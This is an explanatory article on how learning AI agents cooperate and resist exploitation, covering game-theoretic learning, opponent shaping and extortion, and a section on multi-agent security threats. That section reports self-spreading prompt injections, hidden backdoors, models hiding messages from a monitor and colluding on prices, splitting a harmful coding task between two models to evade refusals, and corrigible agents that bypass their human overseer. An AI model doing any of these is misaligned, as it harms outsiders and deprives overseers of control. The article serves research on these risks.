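# Learning strategies for cooperation and security among AI agents

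## What cooperation and security mean for agents that learn

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents are small programs that learn a simple game by trial and error, while others are language models that browse the web, write code or negotiate a price on a person's behalf. More and more of them deal with other agents. For example, trading programs meet on the same market, two people's assistants schedule an appointment, or one agent divides a job and assigns the parts to others. These agents have to cooperate, since much useful work takes more than one party. They also have to resist parties that would cheat them, corrupt them or turn them against their owners. Researchers try to teach both abilities, but training that improves one can weaken the other.

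### How agents learn together

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In a small game, the policy can be a single number, such as the probability of picking one of two moves. In a language model, it consists of billions of numbers that determine which words come next. Reward is the score the agent receives for the results of its actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase that reward.

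One common way to adjust a policy is to use the policy gradient, which gives the rate at which expected reward changes as each adjustable number in the policy increases. The training algorithm can rarely compute this exactly, so it estimates the gradient by letting the agent act. It makes the actions that earned more reward than usual slightly more probable and the rest slightly less so, then repeats the process. These small steps move the policy toward whatever earns reward in training, where conditions may differ from those in use.

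Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, with each agent's reward depending on what the others do. A good response to a partner's habits can therefore stop working as the partner learns new ones. In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself, which gives it an endless supply of partners at its own level, though they all share its habits. Training with shared information addresses the problem of changing partners more directly. During training, a scoring component receives everything that all the agents observe and do, so it can estimate how much each agent contributed to the group's result. After training, the component is removed, and each agent acts only on its own observations.

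### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
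| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting gets the agent 5 instead of 3, and if the partner defects, it gets the agent 1 instead of 0. The partner is in the same position, so two agents that each follow their own interest get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

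Independent learners drift to the same place. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Cooperation earns the agent 3q on average, while defection earns it 5q + (1 − q), which is 1 + 4q. Its expected payoff is therefore

p · 3q + (1 − p)(1 + 4q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q),

and the slope of this in p is −(1 + q). Since q lies between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −1 and −2 and is never positive. The pull toward defection is strongest when the partner cooperates most, because a trusting partner is the one worth cheating. If both agents start out cooperating 90% of the time, and each step moves p by a tenth of the slope, they cooperate about 71% of the time after one step, 39% after three and not at all after seven. Practical algorithms estimate the slope from noisy samples, and usually adjust some underlying number from which p follows, but this changes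 the speed of the drift and not its average direction.

The drift comes from each learner's reward. If each agent instead receives the sum of both payoffs, the slope in p becomes 3 − 2q, which is always at least 1. Both learners then reach full cooperation and collect 6 between them. However, this training produces an agent that always cooperates, and such an agent earns 0 if its counterpart (an agent that serves a different owner or goal) defects.

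### Joint payoff and exploitability

Joint payoff is the total that the agents earn together, which ranges from 2 to 6 in the example. Exploitability is how much an agent loses to a counterpart chosen or trained to take advantage of it. A natural baseline for this loss is the best result the agent could have guaranteed itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always defecting. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns 1 − p against a defector, so its exploitability is p. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, researchers usually measure from the value of the game under perfect play instead. In tests of language models, they often report only the share of attacks that succeed.

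In a single round of this game, the two measures conflict. Two copies of an agent that cooperates with probability p earn 2 + 6p − 2p² together, so increasing p raises both their joint payoff and their exploitability. The conflict eases when agents meet repeatedly and can answer defection with defection, but a high joint payoff then no longer indicates how exploitable they are. Over a hundred rounds, a pair of agents that cooperate unconditionally earns 600 points in total, as does a pair that cooperate until someone defects, and the two pairs leave identical records. Against a permanent defector, the unconditional cooperator earns nothing in a hundred rounds, while the conditional one earns 99 points.

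Joint payoff measures how well agents do with the partners they actually had, whereas exploitability measures how much an agent could lose to the worst possible counterpart. Agents can earn a high joint payoff without ever facing the situations a hostile counterpart would create. Low exploitability doesn't show that an agent can cooperate either, since an agent that refuses every offer and ignores every message is hard to cheat but useless to work with. Exploitability is also harder to measure reliably. An experimenter can calculate joint payoff from the record of play but cannot test every possible counterpart, so a measured exploitability is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and testing with weak attackers can make any agent look safe.

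### Four threats

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025; longer version April 2026) proposes multi-agent security as a field of its own. The field studies the security of systems in which two or more autonomous agents interact by exchanging messages or changing a shared environment. It covers threats that arise or grow through interaction, defences against them, the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of secure protocols and environments, and the points where such systems interact with people and institutions. The paper lists many threats in overlapping categories, four of which call for different kinds of training and are worth treating separately.

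A selfish counterpart, such as the partner who takes 5 and leaves 0, wants a good result for itself and does not seek harm for its own sake. Schroeder de Witt gives the example of free-riders in networks that jointly train a model. They skip their share of the work or withhold their data but still use the result. Exploitability was designed for this threat, and an agent can often counter it by making selfishness unprofitable.

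That remedy fails when a teammate is compromised. A compromised teammate appears to share the agent's goal, but an attacker controls it or has corrupted it. One such robot in a fleet can feed false sensor readings into the map that all the others use to steer. Some corruption may be impossible to detect. Draguns and colleagues (2024) constructed backdoors, hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a secret trigger appears, which standard analysis cannot bring out even with full access to the network. Methods that trace a team's result back to its members help little, because they assume a common goal and honest participation. An agent that prepares for the worst would probably lose the cooperation it was trying to protect. Schroeder de Witt argues that if every teammate might be a traitor, the best response is probably to stop cooperating.

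Instructions that spread between agents are a threat specific to language models, which receive instructions and information through the same channel. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats the text as an instruction. If the instruction includes an order to pass it on, the model spreads the attack to other agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024) demonstrated text prompts that copied themselves from agent to agent. Gu and colleagues (2024) found that a single doctored image could infect up to a million agents in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the population; if the infected group doubled at every step, twenty steps would be enough. The harm depends on which agents communicate with each other as well as on how easily each one is fooled, so testing one agent in isolation misses most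 of it.

Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders or goes against what the agents' operators intended. Motwani and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can, without being trained to do so, hide messages in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model monitors them, and that larger models do it better. Agents can also collude without a secret channel. In market simulations by Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), agents converged on collusive pricing although each had safety instructions in its prompt. This is not a failure by either of the two measures. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, a joint payoff of 6 is a cartel's profit, and a full account has to include the harm to customers.

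### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent has passed a safety test. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who used two language models to write code with deliberate vulnerabilities. Claude 3 Opus was capable and trained to refuse harmful requests, while Llama 2 70B was much weaker and its safeguards had been removed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the job to Claude 3 Opus and the easy but openly malicious parts to Llama 2 70B, the success rate rose to 43%.

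Each of the two models was safe alone, the capable one because it refused to do the harm and the other because it lacked the skill. Combining them made the harm possible without the capable model ever breaking its own rules, because the weaker model would comply with harmful requests. The weaker model would have passed an assessment of the harm it could do alone, which is how developers and regulators mostly judge models now, even though its lack of safeguards makes it hard to call safe. Tools can create the same problem when combined. Permission to read a file and permission to send a message may each be reasonable, but an agent with both can leak the file.

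A guarantee that holds for each agent does not carry over to the group without further argument. Schroeder de Witt allows that a group might still be more robust than any single agent if its members can catch one another's faults. How much trouble a few bad members can cause is largely unsettled. In *Multi-Agent Security*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for work on how well cooperation survives a small number of malicious agents, and on how combinations of systems get past safeguards that hold for each system separately.

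Groups can also fail with no attacker present. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it allows humans to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In the paper's model, which extends a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It counts as corrigible if it estimates that waiting is at least as good as either alternative. An agent unsure whether its action is good has a reason to wait, because the human knows the action's true value and will tend to stop a harmful one. But the human sometimes mistakenly blocks a good action, which is a reason not to wait.

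Agrawal and colleagues calculate exactly when an agent waits if its uncertainty follows a bell curve. Let μ be the value the agent expects from the action, σ the spread of its uncertainty and β the human's tendency to err. The agent waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), so it is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain or the human is more reliable.

In the paper's example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. With σ and β both set to 1, an agent on its own waits for the manager's decision if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, so each would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the joint value is the average of their values weighted by those shares. If the second agent launches without asking,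 the first agent estimates that launching too is worth −0.10, waiting −0.18 and switching off −0.48. It launches because the manager, if asked, might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do badly. Similar reasoning leads the second agent to launch. Both launching is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, the only combination of definite choices from which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. The two agents therefore bypass the manager, even though each is corrigible on its own.

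An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives a starker example, which they offer as an aid to intuition, not an instance of their model. Two nations' cyber-defence systems get 6 each if both wait for their governments and 3 each if both act. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a system does better to wait if its rival waits. But a system that waits while its rival acts gets only 2, so both will act if each expects the other to.

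Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents form a corrigible group, whatever their beliefs and however many they are, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. A small departure from that sum can change the result. With the same settings, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action waits when it is alone. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, the agent no longer waits when the other acts, because 0.55 is over the threshold. The model also has a single human overseer, agents that choose simultaneously without communicating, and beliefs that stay fixed. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the failure can happen, but they don't estimate how often it would happen with trained agents.

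### What protection costs

Defences against these threats have drawbacks, which Schroeder de Witt sorts into two kinds. One is a security-utility trade-off, in which a protective measure constrains the system and makes it less useful. For example, a model can paraphrase everything that agents send each other, to disrupt hidden messages between those that collude. Researchers tried this in ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents work together like the staff of a software company, and had it write five small games ten times each. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 attempts succeeded fully and 16 failed. With a paraphraser that ignored the context of the conversation, 4 succeeded fully and 30 failed; with one that took the context into account, 3 succeeded fully and 33 failed. The sample is small, but the loss is large for a defence that did not eliminate all hidden channels.

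The loss of useful collaboration that a security measure causes, also called the security tax, varies a good deal with the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) put a set of filters between a travel-planning assistant and the outside parties it dealt with. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and the assistant could still carry out its complicated tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that the filters held back information the task did not need, whereas the paraphraser changed every message, including the exact wording the next agent relied on.

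In a security-security trade-off, two protective requirements are incompatible. Schroeder de Witt gives the term only a one-line definition, but at least two conflicts described elsewhere in the paper seem to fit it. The first is between monitoring and privacy. To catch hidden coordination, an overseer has to look into agents' messages and internal states, which contain the private data of the people the agents serve. The second concerns identity. Several proposals for governing agents would give each one cryptographic keys to prove its identity, but colluding agents could use the same keys to set up hidden conversations and to make sure that no investigator is posing as one of them. Withholding the keys would deprive honest agents of a protection against impostors, and it may not do much to prevent collusion, since Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) have described a way for agents to agree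 on secret keys covertly without that infrastructure.

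## Learning to reciprocate by shaping how a partner learns

When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can base its next move on the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

Whether an agent does better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner depends on how much future rounds count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each round relative to the one before it. It can also stand for the probability that another round follows. With the payoffs used so far, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that always defects earns 5 once and 1 from then on, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Always cooperating is better than always defecting if γ exceeds 1/2. An agent that alternates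 between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). Always cooperating is better than alternating if γ exceeds 2/3. No other plan needs checking, because tit-for-tat responds only to the agent's last move.

Tit-for-tat is also hard to exploit, since no partner can get more than 5 points ahead of it. But the game has to be open-ended, because if both sides know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so none in the round before. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* gives mutual defection as the only equilibrium in that case.

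Independent learners rarely find reciprocity, even in a game with no fixed end. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of agents that remembered only the previous round. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Agents that learned independently averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of constant mutual defection. Each of these agents adjusted its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed, so it ignored the main benefit of answering cooperation with cooperation, which is that doing so teaches the partner to cooperate more.

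### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

In opponent shaping, one agent, the shaper, learns to act so that the other agent's learning changes in a way the shaper prefers. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", with a method called LOLA.

Let θ1 and θ2 be the adjustable numbers in the agent's and the partner's policies, and let V1(θ1, θ2) and V2(θ1, θ2) be their expected total rewards. A naive learner, which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, changes θ1 in the direction ∇θ1V1, the slope of its own reward. A LOLA agent instead maximises

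V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η ∇θ2V2(θ1, θ2).

This is the agent's reward after the partner has taken one naive learning step of size η. The partner's step depends on θ1, because what the partner finds profitable depends on how the agent behaves. If the step is small, the objective is approximately

V1(θ1, θ2) + (Δθ2)ᵀ ∇θ2V1(θ1, θ2).

The first term is the reward the agent would get if the partner stayed as it is. The second multiplies each change the partner is about to make by what that change is worth to the agent, and adds up the results. Both factors in the second term depend on θ1, so its slope has two parts. Foerster and colleagues kept the part in which the agent alters the partner's step and dropped the part in which it alters how much the step matters to it. With δ as the agent's own step size, the LOLA update is

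δ ∇θ1V1 + δη (∇θ2V1)ᵀ ∇θ1∇θ2V2.

The new term is again a product of two factors. The first, ∇θ2V1, gives the changes in the partner that would benefit the agent. The second, ∇θ1∇θ2V2, gives the effect of the agent's policy on the direction of the partner's learning. Their product moves the agent toward policies under which the partner, by following its own interest, learns to act in ways that benefit the agent more.

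This does not help in a single round. Suppose again that the agent cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability q. The agent gains from a more cooperative partner, since ∂V1/∂q is 4 − p. But the partner's slope is −(1 + p), so the more the agent cooperates, the faster the partner learns to defect. The extra term is −η(4 − p), which pushes the agent further toward defection. With the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, defecting gains one point whatever the other side does, so the extra term is zero and LOLA is the same as naive learning. In both cases the partner's move cannot affect the agent's, because they move at the same time and never meet again.

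Repetition gives the agent something to offer. Suppose it cooperates with probability a after the partner has cooperated and with probability b after the partner has defected, while the partner simply cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, the slope of the partner's average payoff in q is

(4 − q)(a − b) − (1 + p),

where p is now the agent's overall rate of cooperation. If a equals b, the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the partner's, and the slope is negative as before. Under tit-for-tat, a is 1 and b is 0, and the slope is 3 − 2q, which is always positive. A naive partner therefore learns to cooperate. LOLA's extra term leads the agent there. If a, b and q all start at 1/2, the naive slope is −0.75 for both a and b, so a naive agent would cooperate less in either case. The extra term adds 10.5η to the slope for a and subtracts 14η from the slope for b. As soon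 as η is above about 0.07, the agent becomes more generous toward cooperation and harsher toward defection.

In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. Those LOLA agents knew the exact slopes. When they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 66.4%. The method also worked in the Coin Game, in which two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Independent learners took every coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents could read the numbers in their partner's policy.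 When they had to infer those numbers from the partner's play, only about 60% of the coins they took were their own colour.

### M-FOS: steering a partner over many updates

LOLA looks only one small step ahead, and it needs to know how the partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats the partner's whole course of learning as an outer game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next complete episode of the prisoner's dilemma, and the payoff is the reward from that episode. The partner then updates by whatever rule it uses, and M-FOS chooses again. After 100 such moves, an ordinary search algorithm adjusts how M-FOS chooses, without needing to differentiate through the partner's update. In the simple games M-FOS still observed the partner's current policy, but in the Coin Game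 it saw only past play.

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, so a score above −1 is better than mutual cooperation and one below −2 is worse than mutual defection.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
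| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperative enough. It then alternated between plain defection and a policy that still gave some reward for cooperation, so that the partner's gradual updates always lagged behind. The partner would have done better by defecting throughout.

M-FOS's exploitation of LOLA corrects an earlier impression that LOLA was safe. Foerster and colleagues had tested whether an agent that anticipates LOLA's own update could take advantage of it. That agent scored −1.17 and LOLA scored −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 each that two LOLA agents got. They left open whether a broader search would find an exploit. Lu and colleagues tried two search methods for M-FOS and reported the better result, in which a genetic algorithm found an exploit. The other method, PPO,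 a standard policy-gradient method, ended in ordinary cooperation, with −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA, so an evaluator who used only PPO would have judged LOLA safe.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS earned 44.26 against a naive learner, which earned −24.62. Two naive learners earned 4.25 each when they played each other. Playing against M-FOS raised the joint payoff from 8.5 to 19.6 but left the naive learner far worse off, and two M-FOS agents earned 41.1 together. Schroeder de Witt, who uses M-FOS as a case study in multi-agent security, describes the naive partner as guided toward socially optimal cooperation, but these scores don't support that description.

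### Extortion

Theory had already shown that such one-sided bargains exist. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered the zero-determinant strategies, with which one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores whatever the other does. In the extortionate kind, the relation is

s − 1 = χ(s′ − 1),

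where s is the extortioner's average score, s′ is the partner's, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is a number greater than 1. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is then always χ times its partner's.

To enforce χ = 3, for instance, a player can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always defects against this player gets 1. A partner that always cooperates gets about 1.91, while the extortioner gets 3.73. A learner that follows its own reward will therefore end up cooperating fully, even though the extortioner gains much more. M-FOS learned a close approximation to this strategy when Lu and colleagues paired it with an agent that immediately played the best response to each new policy. The extortioner doesn't need to deceive its partner, because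 each step the partner takes toward full cooperation raises the partner's own reward.

Zero-determinant extortion leaves its victim at least as well off as mutual defection would. A naive learner did worse than that against M-FOS, scoring −2.14 in the table, because the learner needed many small updates to respond to a change of policy.

### When two shapers meet

When two players both use fixed extortionate strategies, each ends up with a payoff of 1. Each strategy requires its user's gain to be a multiple of the other player's, and both requirements can hold only if neither player gains anything. Shapers that keep learning can avoid this outcome. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents first against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, and the agents reached −1.01 each.

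Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why training against naive learners first helps shapers cooperate with each other. A shaper trained against naive learners learns to extort them, which gets it out of mutual defection. When two such shapers meet, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, so extortion gives way to cooperation as both learn. In a group that mixes shapers and naive learners, both pressures act at once. Across 32 runs, mixed groups came to cooperate, whereas groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, a shaper never observes another agent learning in response to its policy, so it never learns that rewarding cooperation works.

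The same account explains LOLA's success and its limits. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. When the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled partner still resembles another shaper, and the agents learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead, such as 20, learned to extort. Two such agents did badly together, though one could still force a newly trained naive learner into unfair cooperation.

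LOLA models its partner incorrectly whenever the partner is also a shaper. *COLA* (Willi and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. The harm is greatest in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and either may swerve. In the version Lu and colleagues used, a collision gives each side −100, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each drove straight on to make the other swerve. COLA corrects this by having each agent model its partner as a shaper. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher and colleagues, 2018) had earlier restored the term that LOLA drops and used it to make learning stable.

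Meulemans and colleagues also improved on the learning rule behind M-FOS. A learner usually updates after a batch of B games played in parallel. One move in one game changes that update by only about 1/B, but the changed partner then plays in all B games. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, therefore credits each move with the average later reward across the batch and gives the reward from the current game a weight of only 1/B. M-FOS puts too much weight on the current game, which obscures the move's effect on the partner's learning. In mixed groups of neural-network agents, COALA-PG shapers cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind they were facing. The same network ended up defecting when trained with the M-FOS rule.

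COALA-PG was also compared with earlier methods in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and each player can briefly freeze the other. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with the earlier methods. They got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. Shaping a partner for one's own benefit therefore does not always leave the partner worse off.

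### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected reward exceeds what the agent expects on average in that situation. Let A1 be the agent's advantage and A2 the partner's. In round t, the agent replaces its own advantage with

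A1(t) + βγ · [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A1(k)] · A2(t),

where β describes how strongly the partner favours actions that are better for it.

The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. The learning rule produces reciprocity because it multiplies the partner's gain by this sum. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and if the agent cooperated now, it would lose 0.8 and its partner would gain 1. If the sum is +2, the adjusted advantage is −0.8 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the interaction has gone badly and the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −1.8, so training makes cooperation much less likely.

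The derivation assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own reward and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward it expects to follow. The second assumption comes from Aghajohari and colleagues' earlier method *LOQA* (2024). It allows the agent to influence the partner by changing the reward the partner expects, without simulating any update. Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA, and LOLA under certain conditions, contain a term of the same form. They also prove that the new term vanishes when both policies are in equilibrium. This removes one source of LOLA's instability, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot move agents out of it once they have settled there.

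In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 16 rounds and 10 training runs, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. The benefit is clearer in the Negotiation Game, where two agents bid for items that one of them values at 5 and the other at 1. They do best if each takes what it values most, but each has an incentive to bid high for everything, and PPO agents did. PPO agents that trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them, which is the weakness of shared reward described earlier. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid high. They needed to know what the items were worth to the other agent, so Duque and colleagues made the values public to keep the comparison fair.

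The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents with a limited view pick apples that stop growing back if the group strips a bush. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where 0 is random play, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of 10 trained agents, so it shows the method's best result rather than its typical one. For groups, the rule sums the partner term over all the other agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses this form for investment decisions. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche et al., 2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models.

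### Cooperation through adapting within a game

All of these methods build the partner's learning into the algorithm in some way. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training against a varied set of partners can be enough to produce cooperation. Their agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It had to work out what kind of partner it had from the play alone. Two quite different training methods both led to cooperation between the learning agents across 10 runs.

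Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages to find the cause. An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner during the game and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, in which a network's behaviour changes with the history it receives while its parameters stay the same. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, because an agent that adapts to whatever earns the most reward will also adapt to an unfair offer. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and the pair moved toward cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found the same sequence, but here one network plays both parts, behaving like a naive learner within a game and like a shaper over the course of training.

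Agents did not cooperate when they had no need to adapt to their partners. Those that never played against the fixed strategies ended in mutual defection, as did those told at the start what type of partner they had. An agent that already knows its partner's type has no reason to watch how the partner plays, so the partner cannot shape what it learns. The second result is surprising, since one might expect agents to cooperate more easily if they can recognise each other.

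The result is not fully settled. With A2C, the more conventional of the two training methods, pairs of extortioners first moved toward cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into defection. The agent that Weis and colleagues extorted had trained only against fixed strategies, so extorting it doesn't show how exploitable the finished cooperators are. Measuring that would require freezing the cooperators and training a new attacker against them.

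### ShapeLLM: shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can shape how another learns. Their method, ShapeLLM, builds on M-FOS and on a simpler version of it from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan and colleagues, 2023). The simpler version merged the outer and inner agents into one network. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D", and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

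Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive learner received the rules and the last round as input, and it updated after every episode. The shaper also received a running count of each outcome in the trial, and it updated only after the trial ended. It could therefore observe its partner change several times and learn from the total effect. After training, each pair played 100 games. The results are averages over five training runs for the shaper and five or ten for the baselines, in which two naive learners trained together.

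| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered payoff for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0. The shaper thus came within 0.04 of the maximum, while its partner kept cooperating for only 0.10 per round. The partner could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting, so it lost 0.90 of a possible 1, more than extortion of the Press and Dyson kind could take. One likely reason is that by the end of training the partner tried defection too rarely to learn that defecting earned more. Joint payoff nonetheless doubled, from 2 to 4.06.

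In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The sensible strategy is to choose at random, but the shaper won nearly every round. In chicken, the shaper drove straight early in training, and its partner learned to swerve.

The shaper succeeded equally well against partners that started out with a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of choosing the first of the two moves, and with reworded instructions. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone explained its advantage by giving one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, scoring 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but when the partner used different letters for the moves, the result reversed to 1.00 against 3.00. The apparent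 benefit came from the models' initial preference for certain letters.

The stag hunt result deserves more weight than the prisoner's dilemma result because the shaper achieved cooperation there with its original payoffs. In that game, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, while hunting hare is safe. Nine of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, but a shaper led every pair to the stag, and both sides gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation appeared only after Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which removed any reason for it to defect on a cooperator. Its score of 5.88 includes this bonus, and in the original payoffs each side got close to 3. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium moved to one in which the shaper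 cooperates and its partner defects.

These experiments always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show whether two language-model shapers would learn to cooperate, as the smaller agents did. They also used one small model, two moves and no conversation.

### What shaping requires of the partner

Whether shaping leads to exploitation or reciprocity depends largely on who the shaper trained with. For this reason, *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes M-FOS as two algorithms, one that trains against naive learners and commonly exploits them, and one that trains against itself and reaches reciprocity. The user of the method, not the partner, chooses between them.

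Shaping works only if the partner keeps learning from their interactions and the shaper can observe the effect. In ShapeLLM, the naive learner retrained after every 20 rounds on only those rounds. A single counterpart would have much less influence on a deployed language model whose developer retrains it every few months on data from many sources. But a model that adapts within a conversation may be open to a similar attack, since the agent that Weis and colleagues extorted had frozen parameters and changed its behaviour only in response to the history it read.

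The partner can also refuse to adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, analyse "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. For example, a generous zero-determinant strategy can ensure that its user's payoff falls short of 3 by exactly twice as much as the other side's. Against the extortioner with χ = 3, this gives the extortioner 2.2 and the unbending player 1.4, which is less than the 1.91 that player would have earned by giving in. But an extortioner that adapts to its own reward now does best by lowering χ toward 1, and both sides' payoffs approach 3 as it does so.

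Chen and Fu's result assumes that the unbending player keeps its strategy fixed while the extortioner learns. A player that follows its own reward at every step would abandon the strategy, because submitting would raise its score from 1.4 to 1.91. A fixed strategy protects an agent from extortion but limits how far it can adjust to honest partners with different habits. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, adjusting to such differences also made the agents open to shaping, which led them to cooperate.

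## Training language models to cooperate without being exploited

Most of the agents in the shaping experiments started as untrained networks. A language model already has tendencies in social dilemmas, acquired from human writing and its developer's training, and any further training starts from those.

### What models do without special training

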